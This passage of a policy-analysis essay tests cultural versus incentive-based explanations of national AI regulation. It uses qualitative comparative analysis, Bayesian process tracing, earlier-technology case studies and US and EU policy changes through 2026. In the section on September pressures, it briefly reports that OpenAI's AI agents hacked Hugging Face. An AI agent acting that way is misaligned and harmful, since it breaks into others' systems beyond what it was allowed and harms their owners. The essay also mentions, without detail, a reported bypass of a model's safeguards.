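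These tests could be applied to the White House's 2026 decision to shorten its planned review of new models. If a culture of rivalry explains the decision, the officials who made it should have thought in terms of rivalry before any company complained. This is a hoop test. Records showing that they held no such views would rule the explanation out, but officials who did hold them could still have acted because of lobbying. A smoking gun for lobbying would be a company's letter proposing the 30-day limit, together with an official's note accepting it for the company's sake. Without such a letter, lobbying would still be possible, because much of it happens by telephone. A drawback of process tracing is that governments keep many of these records secret.

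Statistical comparison adjusts for measured differences between countries, such as income, but it needs many countries, and very few develop frontier AI. For smaller groups, researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis, the method used in the 33-country study of culture and AI readiness.

### Eight countries, three conditions and no culture

In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to ask why some countries govern AI centrally and others spread the task among local governments, companies and other bodies. The method scores how far each country belongs to a group, from 0 (fully out) to 1 (fully in). Sun and Chen scored eight countries on three conditions: high income per person, strong AI research and development, and high ethical risk. The risk score combines reported incidents with gaps in internet use between social groups.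 The decentralisation score combines the number of national and local AI policies with the activity of non-state bodies, open models and datasets, and developer communities.

| | High income | Strong R&D | High ethical risk | Decentralised governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| **United States** | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| **Germany** | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
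| **France** | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| **Brazil** | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| **India** | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| **Singapore** | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| **Russia** | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

They found three combinations that usually led to one approach or the other:

- High income with strong R&D went with decentralised governance.
- High income with weak R&D went with centralised governance.
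- Weak R&D with high ethical risk also went with centralised governance.

The method tests such claims with a measure called consistency. If *x* is a country's score for the condition and *y* its score for the outcome, then

consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*,

where the sums run over all the countries. A score of 1 would mean that no country belongs more to the condition than to the outcome. For strong R&D and decentralised governance, the formula gives 2.91/3.38, or 0.86, which is above the 0.8 that Sun and Chen required.

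In this result, "high income with strong R&D" gives exactly the same figures as strong R&D alone, because a country's score for a combination is its lowest score on any part of it, and all eight countries score at least as high on income as on R&D. The result is also fragile. When Sun and Chen raised the required consistency to 0.85, the combination also had to include high ethical risk, and it accounted for 53% of decentralised governance, down from 77%.

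China is at the top of the table even though its developers must register their models with a national regulator. Its decentralisation score is high partly because Chinese cities and provinces have issued many AI policies of their own, which is a poor measure of how strictly anyone controls the technology. If China had scored 0.2 for decentralisation, the consistency of the R&D result would have fallen to 0.68, and Sun and Chen would have had to reject it.

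The study can't show whether culture matters, because culture is not among its conditions. Sun and Chen bring it in later to explain the scores. Singapore had the income and the R&D for decentralised governance but remained centralised, which they attribute partly to a tradition of central planning. They also mention an American tradition of dispersed authority and a Russian tradition of state-led technology. None of these traditions has a score, so no result could have counted against the cultural explanations.

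Comparing Germany and Singapore may be a weak test of culture, even though their governance differs and their scores on all three conditions fall on the same side of the midpoint. Part of the outcome is the number of local AI policies, so the difference may have more to do with geography than with culture. Germany has 16 states, 13 of which have an AI strategy or agenda, while Singapore is a city-state with no states or provinces.

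With so few countries, adding culture as a fourth condition would not solve the problem. The countries fill only five of the eight possible combinations of the existing three conditions, and a fourth condition would raise the number of possible combinations to 16.

### Updating on evidence

Most evidence favours one explanation without proving it, and a method for revising probabilities can show by how much. As Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, describe, one begins by giving each competing hypothesis a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before the new evidence. The next step is to ask how likely that evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Writing *C* for culture, *I* for incentives and *E* for the evidence, the new probability of culture is

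*P*(*C* | *E*) = *P*(*C*)*P*(*E* | *C*) / [*P*(*C*)*P*(*E* | *C*) + *P*(*I*)*P*(*E* | *I*)].

Suppose a country's largest AI developer threatens to move abroad, and within weeks the government loosens a safety rule. As invented numbers, let the chance of this be 0.2 if culture drives the policy and 0.6 if incentives do. Starting from even odds, the probability that culture drives the policy falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If the chance were the same under both hypotheses, whether 0.6 or 0.01, the probability would stay at 50%. Even a rare event helps decide between the explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other.

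People who start from different positions will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A culturalist who began with 80% confidence in the cultural explanation would now be at 57%, and a materialist who began at 20% would be at 8%. Both have moved towards incentives, and with enough independent evidence they would come to agree. Two newspaper reports based on the same leaked memo are not independent, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

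The numbers are judgements. Fairfield and Charman warn in the published version of *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research, so it makes sense to try other plausible values. If the chances were 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 0.6, the probability of culture would fall only to 37.5%. If they were 0.4 and 0.4, it would not fall at all. If a conclusion disappears under such small changes, the evidence for it is weak. Writing the numbers down is still useful because it makes people say what they would have expected if they were wrong.

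### When culture filters incentives

Many scholars would reject the choice between culture and incentives. They might say that governments respond to incentives, but that culture determines which ones they notice and how they interpret them. For example, culture might lead a government to take a clean inspection report as proof of its rival's cunning. This view is plausible but harder to refute than either simpler hypothesis.

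Suppose each of the three hypotheses starts with a probability of one third. If culture filters incentives, the government might loosen the rule after the developer's threat or might ignore the threat, depending on the culture. Without more detail, the best estimate of the probability that it loosens the rule is 0.5.

| | Culture alone | Incentives alone | Culture filters incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
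| **Chance that the government loosens the rule** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Probability if it does** | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| **Probability if it does not** | 47% | 24% | 29% |

The filter hypothesis ends up with a probability between 29% and 38%, close to where it started, while the other two move much more. If the government gives way to one threat and ignores another, the filter hypothesis even becomes slightly more probable than the others, at 38% against 37% for incentives and 25% for culture. It roughly predicted a mixed record, but it did not predict which threat would succeed. Ten concessions in a row would reduce its probability only to about 14%, and few governments will ever make ten independent decisions of this kind.

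Supporters can also adjust the hypothesis to fit the outcome unless they say beforehand which incentives get through the filter. For example, a researcher might find from older records that a government reacts strongly to foreign threats but rarely to employers' complaints. The hypothesis would then predict that the government loosens safety rules when a rival catches up, but not when a developer threatens to leave. If the chance of a concession to the developer under this hypothesis is now only 0.1, and the government makes one anyway, the probability of the hypothesis falls from 33% to 11%. Specifying the incentives beforehand makes the hypothesis easier to refute, but it also means that a correct prediction supports it more strongly.

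The same rule applies to the evidence on AI and earlier technologies. Each explanation has to predict something that the others do not:

| Evidence | If culture drives policy | If incentives drive policy | If culture filters incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier technologies** | A country handles different dangerous technologies in a similar way, even when the stakes differ | Its strictness varies with what it stands to gain or lose from each technology | The same kind of threat prompts action each time, while other costs and benefits have little effect |
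| **Policy changes inside one country** | Policy changes slowly, or after a shock or a new group's rise has changed the dominant beliefs | Policy changes soon after elections, lobbying or a shift in the technology race | Policy responds quickly to some incentives and repeatedly ignores others of similar size |
| **China** | Long-standing forms of control survive even when they cost growth or technological progress | Rules loosen when growth or China's position in the race is in danger, and tighten when it is secure | Economic rules loosen under pressure, but political controls do not |
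| **Military AI** | Armed forces facing similar threats make different choices about autonomy | Armed forces facing similar threats make similar choices, whatever their traditions | They adopt similar weapons but give commanders different degrees of control |
| **AI developers** | Companies from one country resemble one another more than foreign companies in the same market position | Companies in the same market position behave alike wherever they are based | Companies follow similar commercial pressures but respond differently to their governments' security demands |

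## What earlier technologies show

Scholars have already gathered some of the evidence on earlier technologies by comparing European and American rules on health, safety and the environment, and by comparing how armed forces adopted precision weapons.

### One hundred risks

Many people believe Europeans are cautious by culture and Americans are optimistic about technology. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested this belief on a random sample of risks, because earlier scholars had mostly generalised from a few hand-picked cases. They gathered nearly 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, removed those from other regions, merged duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random.

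Two researchers scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They gave +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. A region that regulated first counted as stricter until the other caught up. The researchers also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, to give doubtful scores less weight. The average score across all risks and years was 0.04 with this weighting and −0.02 without it. Neither differs significantly from zero.

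| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| **Equally strict throughout** | 33 |
| **Europe stricter throughout** | 11 |
| **United States stricter throughout** | 9 |
| **Shift towards greater European strictness** | 21 |
| **Shift towards greater American strictness** | 14 |
| **Back and forth, or more complex** | 12 |

There was a slight shift towards Europe after about 1990. Sixteen risks moved one point in Europe's direction, and five moved two points, from an American lead to a European one. Thirteen moved one point the other way, and one moved two. The net change is (16 + 10) − (13 + 2) = 11 points across 100 risks, an average of 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1.

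The method is biased toward ties, because the researchers recorded one whenever they lacked information. For 12 of the 33 risks scored "equal", they found no rules at all. Even without those 12, equal strictness is still the most common result. The scores cover written rules, not enforcement, and give trivial risks the same weight as deadly ones. The researchers also often used the strictest rule they could find in any European country to represent "Europe", so its score does not describe any one nation's culture.

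The team's later book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), added a dozen case studies. As Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) explain in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism. They attribute these differences to particular crises, institutions and people rather than to broad national approaches. Each side also borrowed from the other. The EU, for example, adopted the American practice of assessing a rule's likely costs and benefits. In a summary of the book for the Jacques Delors Institute, a European think tank, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) conclude that the belief in a more cautious Europe rests largely on stereotypes.

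The political scientist David Vogel disagrees. The Regulatory Review summarises Vogel's view that American rules were generally stricter until about 1990 and European rules have been stricter since. Vogel gives mostly political reasons, such as changes in public opinion and in what leaders wanted. Scholars Strategy Network adds that American Republicans turned against regulation just as Sweden, Finland and Austria, which had strong environmental policies, joined the EU in 1995. Vogel also objects that a random sample is of little use for studying important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues reply that business causes at least 80 of their 100 risks, and that only five of those show the full reversal Vogel describes.

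Which side is right hardly matters for the strategic culture explanation. A lasting national attitude to risk does not explain either a reversal within one generation or the lack of an overall difference well, and both sides reject the idea of fixed risk cultures. A culturalist could still argue that culture makes people cautious about some dangers and not others, but would have to say beforehand which ones. Hammitt and colleagues found significant differences in only two or three of the categories they compared, and American rules were stricter in each. They did not measure incentives, so their results do not show that incentives caused the mixed pattern either.

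For AI, the results are most useful as a base rate. By 2004 Europe was stricter on 25 of the risks with a simple pattern, the United States was stricter on 21, and the two were equally strict on 42. A stricter European rule was therefore about as likely as a stricter American one, so the EU's later passage of a broader AI law than the United States is weak evidence of a cautious culture. The comparison is limited because few of the sampled risks involve a race between rival states, and because the scores change at most once a year, which is too slow to capture some changes in AI policy.

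### How governments decide what is safe

Two countries can have equally strict rules but reach them in very different ways. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, uses the term "civic epistemology" for the ways a nation's public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. Her *Civic Epistemologies* treats these expectations as part of a country's political culture.

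Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, compared policy on abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops in three countries:

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How policymakers saw biotechnology** | A stream of products | A new process | A joint programme of science, technology and the state |
| **What mainly governs innovation** | The market, with courts settling complaints later | Expert bodies | Detailed laws |
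| **Assisted reproduction** | Private clinics largely choose which tests to offer | A central authority licenses clinics | The law bans surrogacy and limits the number of embryos |
| **Modified crops** | Agencies apply existing product laws | Officials examine each crop, after a national debate | A 2004 law requires a public register and makes growers liable for contamination |

Strictness varied by technology, much as Hammitt and colleagues found. Britain had Europe's most permissive policy on embryonic stem cells but was the most reluctant of the three countries to accept modified crops. In the United States, President George W. Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research, while farmers planted more modified crops than those in any other country. In Jasanoff's account, each country's method of deciding stayed fairly constant. Culture may therefore affect the form of a rule more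 than its strictness.

The argument has two weaknesses. Jasanoff counts established practices, such as the American habit of going to court, as part of political culture, which risks the same circularity as Gray's definition of strategic culture. She also needs another explanation for Bush's policy, which does not fit a country that usually welcomes experiments. She suggests that Bush was holding together an electoral coalition that included opponents of abortion, which is plausible but explains the policy by votes rather than by culture.

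Jasanoff's scheme fits AI policy fairly well, though she published it long before frontier models existed. Britain relies on an institute of experts, and the US federal government relies on companies to cooperate. The details fit less well. Britain's fertility regulator has legal powers to license clinics, while its AI Security Institute has no statutory basis. The categories are also broad enough that some resemblance was likely. They are more useful for predicting whether a government will turn to experts, courts or legislation than for predicting how much risk it will accept.

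### Who gained from Europe's ban on modified crops

Genetically modified crops, such as plants altered to resist pests, are the best-known case of European caution. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, but the EU approved almost none from late 1998 to April 2004.

Jasanoff begins her explanation with knowledge and trust. In 1986 the White House decided that genetic modification was an extension of older breeding methods and that existing laws were enough to regulate it. British policy was also fairly permissive until 1996, when it emerged that government experts had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not spread to people, and had concealed how uncertain they were. The public stopped trusting official assurances and turned away from genetically modified food.

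Jackson and Anderson (2005), in *What's behind GM food trade disputes?*, looked instead at who gained. The United States grew about 40% of the world's maize and 43% of its soybeans, the main modified food crops, while the EU grew 6% and 1%. European farmers therefore had little to gain from the new seeds, and small farms close together would have found it expensive to keep modified and ordinary crops apart. Jackson and Anderson used a model of the world economy to estimate the effects of different policies once the United States, Canada and Argentina had adopted modified maize and oilseeds:

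| European policy | Real income of EU farm households | Real income of US farm households | Yearly effect on the EU economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free imports** | −0.03% | −0.18% | +$267 million |
| **Ban on imports from the three countries** | +0.74% | −0.36% | −$3,145 million |
| **Free imports, but some consumers avoid the crops** | −0.05% | −0.20% | +$326 million |
| **EU farmers adopt the crops too** | −0.05% | −0.19% | +$406 million |

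The ban was the only one of these policies that helped European farmers, at a considerable cost to the economy as a whole. One would expect this if a small group with a lot at stake had more influence than the public. But the model assigns no value to consumers' wish to avoid modified food, and it shows only that farmers gained, not that they asked for the ban. *Trade, standards, and the political economy of genetically modified food* adds a model of lobbying in which differences in how much farmers on each side of the Atlantic could expect to gain from the crops may be enough to explain the split in policy.

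Animal feed helps to separate the two accounts. According to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, Europe imports very large amounts of genetically modified feed, because its livestock farmers need soybeans and it grows very few. If Europeans distrusted the technology itself, they should have objected to feeding modified crops to farm animals. A culturalist can answer that shoppers do not see what a pig has eaten, but this would make the aversion much shallower than a deep cultural belief. Adoption also differs within Europe. *Investigating the status of transgenic crops in Iran*, which compares Iran's policy with those of other countries, notes that Spain is the only European country where many farms grow modified crops. They grow a pest-resistant maize, which has paid off where the pests are common.

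Interests do not explain everything either. China kept delaying approval of modified food crops, although Jackson and Anderson estimate that it would have gained about $840 million a year by joining the adopters if modified rice and wheat had also been available. They suggest that China may have been waiting for its own varieties to avoid paying foreign patent holders. Like Jasanoff's explanation of Bush's policy, this adds a new cause to account for a case that does not otherwise fit.

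In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law on plants altered by newer methods such as gene editing. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to the rules for such plants in three decades. Officials will judge the plants mainly by their characteristics rather than by how breeders made them, according to The Brussels Times's *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Plants with small changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional. The old rules will still apply to plants with more extensive changes, and plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller cannot count as conventional.

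Judging the product rather than the process is close to the approach Jasanoff had identified as American. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, defended it as a matter of competitiveness and said that European farmers had long wanted these tools, according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026). *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which the share of Europeans reluctant about modified food fell from 86% in 1999 to 60% in 2019. Most were still reluctant, so the law fits farmers' wishes better than public opinion.

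Overall, material interests explain more than distrust of experts does about which products Europe kept out, imported anyway or later allowed. Distrust helps explain why a ban was popular and why it came after the mad cow crisis.

European interests in AI differ from those in crops. An import ban protected European maize growers from American competitors, but most European companies that use frontier AI buy it from abroad, so a ban would raise their costs. Their position is much like that of livestock farmers who buy imported soybeans. If interests drive policy, the EU should put demands on foreign developers without driving them away, and should relax rules that mainly burden European users. Pressure to relax those rules may also build faster than it did for crops. *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), published by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology,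 reports more than eight years of negotiation before the 2026 law. AI developers would replace their models many times in that period.

### Soviet theory and American weapons

In the 1970s, new electronics let armed forces find targets far behind the front and hit them with guided weapons. Military thinkers later called the resulting change in warfare the "revolution in military affairs". Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) examines why three armed forces took it up in such different ways. The Soviet Union developed the theory before it had the weapons. The United States built the weapons for about a decade without rethinking how wars are fought. Israel was the first to use them in battle and the last to develop a theory, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book.

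Adamsky's chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* describes how Soviet officers had concluded by the mid-1970s that warfare was undergoing a third great change, after mechanised armies and nuclear weapons. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, promoted their ideas. The most important was the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network linking sensors, commanders and long-range weapons so that an army could destroy a target before it moved. Soviet forces practised parts of this in large exercises in the early 1980s. American officers, who were well ahead in the technology, mostly saw it as a better way to hit the second wave of a Soviet attack.

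Adamsky attributes the difference to culture. In this account, Soviet officers came from a collectivist society and learned to think about a whole system and its theory before its parts. Americans tended to divide a problem into pieces and trust engineering to solve them. Israelis valued improvisation and had little patience with theory.

Material incentives could also explain the Soviet lead in theory. The new weapons threatened Soviet plans for a war in Europe, and Soviet industry could not match them, so Soviet officers had strong reason to study them closely. Adamsky replies that their discussions began before NATO had settled on its new doctrines and went well beyond finding a countermeasure. The better evidence for culture is that Soviet officers had long been used to deriving new doctrine from military history, and they adapted a theory of "deep operations" from the 1930s. But this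 was a habit of the General Staff and need not have come from Russian society as a whole.

Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, points out that the three cases are parts of one story, so they are not three separate tests. Soviet theorists learned from American weapons tests, and American analysts later studied the Soviet theory and copied some of it.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz offers a different explanation. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost, which falls if the technology also has civilian uses, and on organisational capacity, meaning how well an armed force can change its structure and routines. Horowitz judges this capacity by how much the organisation spends on experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task, and how old it is. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation,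 so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it operates, so newer groups adopted it more readily than established ones.

Horowitz's theory accounts well for what happened next in the Soviet Union. Adamsky himself says that the Soviet economy could not produce enough of the weapons. Ogarkov also fell out with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and lost his post in 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev's government then refused to pay for the programme. Adamsky mentions culture among the reasons for the failure, but most of the evidence in the chapter concerns money, politics and rivalry between officials.

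Cost and capacity do less to explain why the theory came first in Moscow. The United States had the money to develop both the weapons and the theory, but it put off work on the theory for years. Adamsky's account therefore better explains how armed forces understand a new technology, while Horowitz's better explains whether they can field it. The two accounts overlap where willingness to experiment is part of an organisation's culture, so it helps that Horowitz assesses capacity from budgets and organisational age rather than inferring it from adoption.

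Private companies do most AI development, and civilian customers help pay for it. On Horowitz's reasoning, many governments should be able to afford an existing model, even though very few countries can build one at the frontier. Organisational capacity should then determine which governments use AI well. A ministry that cannot reorganise itself to use AI may look from outside as if it is being cautious about AI's risks. To tell caution from incapacity, researchers would need to know whether officials had considered using a system and rejected it because of the danger.

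Adamsky's findings apply more narrowly. Officials in one country might see an AI model as a useful tool while officials in another see the same model as a fundamental change, and their institutions' habits of thought could help explain why. But Soviet officers had nearly a decade to move from their first theories to the exercises of the early 1980s. Developers will replace today's AI models long before officials working at that pace finish a theory of them.

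## When policy changes inside one country

A fixed national culture cannot by itself explain why a government adopts a rule one year and drops it the next, so reversals within one country are the easiest test of cultural explanations. Stable policy is a weaker test, because a rule may last only because it is hard to repeal. A US president can revoke an executive order alone, while an EU regulation changes only if the European Commission proposes an amendment and both the Parliament and the member governments accept it.

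### The American reversal of 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies for national defence. By January 2024, developers whose models posed national security risks had to give the Commerce Department their safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. For about a year, frontier developers had a binding duty in the United States but not in the EU, where none of the AI Act's obligations had taken effect.

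Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July the White House published an AI Action Plan aimed at "red tape and onerous regulation", as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

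The most obvious change before the repeal was the party in power. The technology race is unlikely to have triggered the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not alarm American investors with its cheap and capable model until late January 2025. A fixed national culture is no better an explanation, since the same country had adopted the reporting duty only fifteen months before the repeal.

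The remaining explanations are the interests of Trump's supporters, many of them in the technology industry, and their beliefs. The two are hard to separate even in one person. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that America would have won the race with China if its technology made up, say, 80% of the world's computing power in five years (FedScoop, *White House AI czar on race with China*). A believer in national rivalry and an investor in American technology can both support that goal of market share.

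The reversal was also narrower than the rhetoric suggested. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the Action Plan still favoured research on controlling AI and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The reversal removed a legal duty on companies, but officials of both parties still wanted to know what the models could do.

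### What the federal executive did in 2026

The next turn is a better test, because the president and his party stayed the same. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help, and gave access only to selected partners. Over the following months, the executive took these steps:

| Date | Action | Legal force |
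|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | Asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos | Request |
| **Spring** | Arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements |
| **June 2** | Ordered agencies to design a review of up to 30 days for the most capable models | Voluntary for developers |
| **June 12** | Barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, a version with extra safeguards | Binding until June 30 |
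| **June** | Asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners | Request |
| **September 29** | Agreed an accord with six companies on audits and board oversight | Not enforceable |
| **October** | Announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead its work on AI | Administrative |
| **December 3** | Set dates with the companies for carrying out the accord | Voluntary |

The White House had no specific authority to block a model in the spring, and Anthropic could in theory have refused its request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

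The order of June 2 did little to change that. Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. The order also rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, however, the government used export controls to much the same effect as a licence requirement. The ban followed a report from Amazon of a way around Fable's safeguards. Because it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, the company disabled both models for its customers. When the Commerce Department lifted the ban, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Classifying American policy from the order's text alone would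 therefore miss the strictest action the executive took that year.

The administration had repealed Biden's reporting duty, yet it was now holding back its own country's best models. A stable belief in winning the race cannot explain this change, but Mythos can. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in officials' statements to the model's announcement, after months in which they had dismissed such national security concerns. The June order also fits the threat. It covers models that can attack computer networks, which the government has to defend, and ignores risks such as loss of control that Mythos had demonstrated less vividly.

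The cancelled signing in May shows a different incentive. Trump called it off after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). They reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted." Trump himself said he wanted to protect the lead over China, in remarks quoted in *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (Magnolia Tribune, 2026).

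China's position cannot have changed overnight, so lobbying better explains the timing. But the lobbyists may have won by talking about China. Their victory was also limited. Lennett notes that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the campaign did not produce that clause. The final order did shorten the review from 90 days to 30.

The shorter review period fits the companies' commercial interests better than it fits a race with China over capability. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports a June interview in which Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. A 90-day review would equal a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day review a ninth to a sixth. But these fractions overstate the loss, because a developer can go on training its next model while officials test the finished one. A review before release therefore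 delays sales by its full length but may barely delay research.

By September the pressure was coming from several sources. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. On September 14 Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. He presented the accord on September 29.

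Trump's beliefs about rivalry or catastrophe probably did not change in a fortnight. With midterm elections five weeks away, he had a reason to be seen to act, and the accord let him do so while requiring little of the companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) quotes him saying that the companies would "police themselves" and calling the commitment "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes a one-page document with a vague reference to future laws. The December 3 deadlines made it somewhat more concrete. According to CNA, a committee of each company's independent directors should review compliance by January 31, 2027, though the companies committed only to "aim" for that date.

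### Amodei, Sacks and Congress

On November 30 Amodei proposed turning such commitments into law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the law would require risk assessments, independent audits, and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Unlike the review that the White House shortened, this wait would slow research itself, and would do so with every generation of models.

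Sacks, by then an outside adviser who helped lead the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies support because smaller ones cannot afford to comply with them. In September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI in a post that they were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He wrote that fear of lawsuits and customers' demand for reliable products already gave them reason to do so, and that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

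In his September argument, Sacks assumed that each company could choose restraint on its own. Companies in a trust dilemma cannot, and Amodei argued that only a law could make everyone comply. With two companies in the lead, a private agreement might be enough, but Sacks also objected to suspending antitrust law to allow one. His charge of capture has some force against rules with high fixed costs, such as audits, but less against the waiting period, which would mainly affect the companies that release frontier models most often.

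Congress moved further than the White House, at least in proposed legislation. In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. In July they introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there was a revised FRONTIER Act, Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

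The bills differ in how strictly they would regulate AI. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, which could stop AI research that runs without human involvement. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

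Six months is too short for national culture to have turned against overriding state laws. Hacking incidents and an election during that time both gave politicians reasons to want stricter rules. But part of the change is due to who wrote the bills. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Until Republicans vote for one of the bills, the change may reflect the Democrats' confidence after the midterms more than the views of Congress as a whole.

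State laws give a longer record of how lobbying works. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, but the governor vetoed it after strong objections from industry. The state enacted a lighter law in 2025. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to that bill in July and removed it before passage, and New York dropped a similar requirement from its own law. Illinois kept one. California has the most to lose if developers leave, so a theory based on jobs and tax revenue fits both its retreat and the stricter rule in Illinois. The theory fits New York less well, since New York has fewer frontier developers to protect than California.

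### The European Union protects its developers, then its users

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI mainly by use. Systems for hiring staff or assessing borrowers would be high-risk, whatever model they ran on. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the member governments agreed to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI and settle the details later. The Parliament asked for stricter rules in June 2023.

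In November 2023, late in the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. All three had the same governments as in December 2022, so neither slow cultural change nor new leadership explains their position.

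Two of them did have something new to protect. Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, was developing models to compete with American ones, and a former French digital minister was among its advisers. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, announced more than $500 million in new funding that November. A theory of material incentives predicts that a government will relax a rule once a domestic company might have to obey it.

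The material explanation fits France, which had Mistral, and Germany, which had Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no comparable developer. Italy may have hoped for one, or wanted French and German support on industrial policy. CSIS also reports that member governments were reluctant from the outset to impose duties on frontier developers. If so, Mistral and Aleph Alpha strengthened an existing reluctance, and the common position of 2022, which left the details for later, was never a firm commitment.

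The three governments did not get their way. The final agreement of December 2023 imposed binding duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful, with a partial exemption for openly published models that suited Mistral. Brando Benifei, an Italian who was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, opposed the Italian government's position. National beliefs cannot explain that disagreement, although the politicians' different parties and institutions might.

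The second change came after the Act had become law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission let the rules for models take effect that August, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that became law in July 2026. The amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months.

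Who benefits from each rule helps explain the choice. The high-risk duties affect hospitals, banks, manufacturers and employers all over Europe, while the rules for the most powerful models fall mostly on American companies. The interests behind Europe's policy on modified crops suggested the same pattern of demands on foreign developers and relief for European users. This comparison is only a partial test, since it was drawn after the outcome was known. The delay also had an administrative reason, because the bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and without standards companies could not be sure how to comply.

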